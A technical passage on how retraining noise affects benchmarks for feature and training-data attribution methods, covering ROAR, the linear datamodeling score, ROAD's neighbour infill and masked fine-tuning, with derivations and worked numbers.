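Two evaluator models per altered dataset are enough to estimate the retraining noise separately. Let $V$ be the variance of the paired differences across explained models, and let $W$ be the variance of those differences across individual evaluator runs, averaged over explained models. With $R$ evaluator runs per altered dataset, $V-W/R$ estimates how much of the variance comes from the explained models. In the table, $V$ is 5.5. If $W$ were 2, the estimate with two evaluator runs would be 4.5, a standard deviation of 2.1 points. An estimate near zero would suggest that the explained model's seed hardly affects this comparison.

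With five explained models, such an estimate is rough. The table's differences have a standard deviation of 2.35 points, but the 95% interval for the true value runs from 1.4 to 6.7. A benchmark meant mainly to measure the effect of the seed would need more explained models.

How many evaluator runs to use for each explained model depends on costs as well as noise. Let $c_s$ be the cost of adding an explained model and computing its attributions, and $c_e$ the cost of an evaluator run. If $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$ again stand for the seed's separate effect on each method and the retraining noise, minimising the variance of a comparison for a fixed budget gives

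$$R=\frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_v}\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_e}}.$$

With the earlier invented values of 1.5 points for $\sigma_v$ and 1 for $\sigma_e$, one evaluator run per explained model is best if adding another explained model takes as much compute as two evaluator runs. If slow attributions raise that compute to 20 evaluator runs, three runs per explained model are best.

Research groups could also share trained models. Sellam and colleagues released all 25 of their BERT models so that others would not have to repeat the pretraining, which took about 1,728 hours of processor time per run on Google's machine-learning chips. A public set of image classifiers trained from different seeds, with their attributions already computed, would greatly reduce the computation other groups need for crossed benchmarks.

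### Retraining noise in training-data attribution

Training-data attribution methods estimate how a model's output would change if some training examples were missing. Researchers test these methods by removing examples and retraining, so these tests have the same retraining noise as ROAR.

The most common test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data, each often half the full set. For each of many test inputs, known as queries, they measure the rank correlation between the outputs the attribution method predicted and the outputs of the retrained models. They then average the correlations across queries.

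In this score, the correct answer for a subset is the average output over all training seeds, so the score measures how well a method predicts the results of a training recipe rather than of one trained network. Researchers approximate this average with a few runs. For example, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, tested methods for image generators on 100 subsets with five seeds each, or 500 retrained models per benchmark. For a dataset of artworks, they used 50 subsets and 250 models.

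#### How noise shrinks the correlation

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much the remaining noise lowers the score. Let $G$ be the predicted output for a random subset, and $F$ the average output over seeds. A single retrained model has output $F+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero for every subset. Averaging $R$ independent runs gives

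$$\bar f=F+\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\varepsilon_r .$$

Because the noise averages zero and is independent of the prediction, the covariance between $G$ and $\bar f$ is the same as between $G$ and $F$. But the noise raises the variance of the output from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. With $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$, the observed correlation is therefore

$$\operatorname{Corr}(G,\bar f)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(G,F)}{\sigma_G\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}}=\frac{\operatorname{Corr}(G,F)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}} .$$

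If retraining noise has the same variance as the effect of changing the subset, $\lambda$ is 1. The measured correlation is then 0.71 times its true value with one run, and 0.91 times its true value when five runs are averaged.

The derivation is exact for Pearson correlation over all possible subsets. The benchmark uses rank correlation, so Vary and colleagues convert between the two with a formula that assumes normally distributed data. The conversion's average error stayed below 0.006 across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs.

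They also measured the noise in three experiments. The table applies the formula to their median values of $\lambda$ to show what fraction of the true correlation remains.

| Experiment | $\lambda$ | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

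The usual five runs are nearly enough for the two language models but reduce the correlation by almost a quarter for the image classifier. Much of this difference may arise because the language models all started from the same pretrained weights, while the image classifiers started from random ones.

Even retraining cannot achieve a perfect score. Mlodozeniec and colleagues include a reference that predicts each output by retraining one model on the subset. Under the same noise model, its correlation with an average of $R$ other runs is $1/\sqrt{(1+\lambda)(1+\lambda/R)}$. With $\lambda=1$ and $R=5$, this correlation is only 0.65, so a score of 0.5 would be better than it seems when compared with a perfect score of 1.

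A ROAR score is an average accuracy, so retraining noise makes it less precise but doesn't bias it. The same noise always shrinks the correlation towards zero. For any one query, it shrinks the correlation by the same factor for every method, which preserves their order but brings their scores closer together. On CIFAR-10 with one run, true correlations of 0.40 and 0.30 would become about 0.19 and 0.14, so telling them apart would take more subsets.

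Noise from the models that an attribution method analyses is more likely to change the ranking, because some methods are more sensitive to it than others. Researchers often reduce this noise by averaging attributions from several models. Vary and colleagues show that the effect follows a similar formula, $1/\sqrt{1+c/E}$, where $E$ is the number of attribution runs averaged and $c$ is the method's noise-to-signal ratio. Two runs were usually enough to predict the score of a much larger ensemble, but a noisier method that uses one model per run needed five on CIFAR-10.

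#### Splitting a budget between subsets and repeats

With a fixed number of retrainings, more runs per subset mean fewer subsets. For example, 500 retrainings allow 100 subsets with five runs each or 250 subsets with two. Fewer runs per subset leave more bias in the correlation, while fewer subsets make it less precise.

Vary and colleagues find that plain averaging works best when the number of runs per subset grows with the cube root of the budget. With eight times the budget, the best split is four times as many subsets and twice as many runs on each, which roughly halves the error.

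They recommend correcting for the noise instead. To estimate $\sigma_F^2$, which is used in the correlation formula, the method takes the variance of the subset averages and subtracts the variance between runs on the same subset divided by $R$. Two runs per subset are enough, so the rest of the budget can go towards more subsets. Quadrupling the budget then halves the error. In their experiments, two runs per subset reproduced the standard five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

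They also correct another bias, caused by using few subsets. If $\rho$ is the true rank correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, which compares the order of every pair, the usual estimate from $M$ subsets is off by $3(\tau-\rho)/(M+1)$ on average. With $\rho=0.3$, normally distributed data and ten subsets, it is about 0.03 too low. Averaging over more queries doesn't remove the bias, because the estimate is too low on average whenever $\rho$ is positive and larger than $\tau$. On CIFAR-10, corrected estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96.

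The noise correction can fail when $\lambda$ is very large because the estimate of $\sigma_F^2$ may be close to zero or negative. Vary and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the estimate of a quarter of the observed variance. This keeps the result stable but leaves some of the bias when $\lambda/R$ exceeds 3.

### Filling in removed pixels with ROAD

A benchmark without evaluator models has no retraining noise. Keep-and-fine-tune tests still have some, because they continue training the explained model. ROAD avoids this noise by querying the explained model directly and filling in the removed pixels so that the altered images look more natural.

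Rong and colleagues designed ROAD after finding that the shape of a deletion can reveal the class. Suppose a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and a faithful attribution leads ROAR to cover the object with a grey patch. A new classifier can learn the answer from the position of the patch, so accuracy stays high and the attribution scores badly.

One experiment measured how much real deletions reveal by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only maps of which pixels an attribution method had selected, not their colours. For one method, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for full images.

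Let $x'$ be the altered image, $C$ its class and $M$ the map of deleted pixels. Rong and colleagues split the information that an evaluator model can use into three terms:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what they want to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the deletion. The third cancels the second if the altered image doesn't reveal which pixels are missing. A constant grey fill reveals them exactly, so the third term is zero and the full effect of the shape remains.

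ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of $\tfrac16$ and the four diagonal ones $\tfrac1{12}$. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't easily recognise the filled-in pixels.

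Retraining affected the rankings much less with ROAD's fill than with the grey fill. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining, deleting the most important pixels first. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.15 with the grey fill and 0.84 with ROAD's fill. When they deleted the least important pixels first, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.94. They conclude that benchmarks can skip retraining. Without it, evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

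#### Variation that remains

ROAD removes the variance that comes from retraining, but not the variance that comes from training the explained model. Rong and colleagues report five runs of each test, apparently all with the same explained ResNet-18. For SmoothGrad on integrated gradients, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.85 points with ROAR and at most 0.13 with ROAD. The remaining variation probably comes from random noise in SmoothGrad and in the values that replace removed pixels, so ROAD's low standard deviation doesn't show that the method would score similarly with a new explained model.

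Each evaluation takes only 33 seconds, so it is practical to test whether rankings change with the training seed. Testing eight methods on 20 explained models would take about an hour and a half, plus the time to train the models and compute the attributions. Researchers could then count ranking reversals between seeds. Duan and colleagues found that ROAD rankings differ between architectures and datasets, which is a good reason to check seeds too.

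Filling in pixels from their neighbours also makes redundancy a problem again. In the two-weight example, run A uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy. If the test deletes $x_1$ and fills it in from $x_2$, the input is restored and the output doesn't change. The exact attribution then appears wrong because $x_1$ seems unimportant. Filling with zero would reveal run A's reliance on $x_1$, but it would also create an input unlike any in the training data.

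### Training the explained model on masked inputs

For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* changes the explained model so that it is used to missing words. The paper objects that retraining after the deletion is expensive, can leak the label and tests a different model from the one that people want to understand. Its alternative, masked fine-tuning, prepares the model in advance:

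1. In each training batch, leave half of the texts intact.
2. For each of the other texts, choose a masking rate at random between 0 and 100%, and mask that share of its tokens at random.
3. Use both intact and masked validation texts to decide when to stop training.

Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training also used texts with missing tokens. Masked fine-tuning covers the full range of masking rates, which matters because the faithfulness test gradually masks every token.

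The test then follows Recursive ROAR, but it computes every new attribution with the same model instead of training new models. An attribution method counts as faithful if performance falls below its level under random masking.

Random masking during training doesn't guarantee that every masked text will be in-distribution for the model, because an attribution method may select unusual combinations of words to mask. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* therefore compares the model's internal activations on the masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. A statistical test can detect a difference between the two, but failing to detect one doesn't prove that there is none.

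The paper applied this to RoBERTa on 16 datasets, training with five seeds and reporting 95% confidence intervals. Methods that mask words to measure their importance were generally more faithful than gradient methods. This is plausible, since the models were trained on masked inputs, but the masking methods also resemble the test more closely, and one of them searches directly for the masking order that gets the best score.

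Masked fine-tuning eliminates retraining variance because the same model is used for both the attributions and the test. Explained-model variance remains, but researchers can estimate it with five seeds. Training with masks may also reduce it, as random deletions did in the two-weight example.

The test can be run on the exact model that an organisation plans to use, provided that it uses masked fine-tuning from the start.
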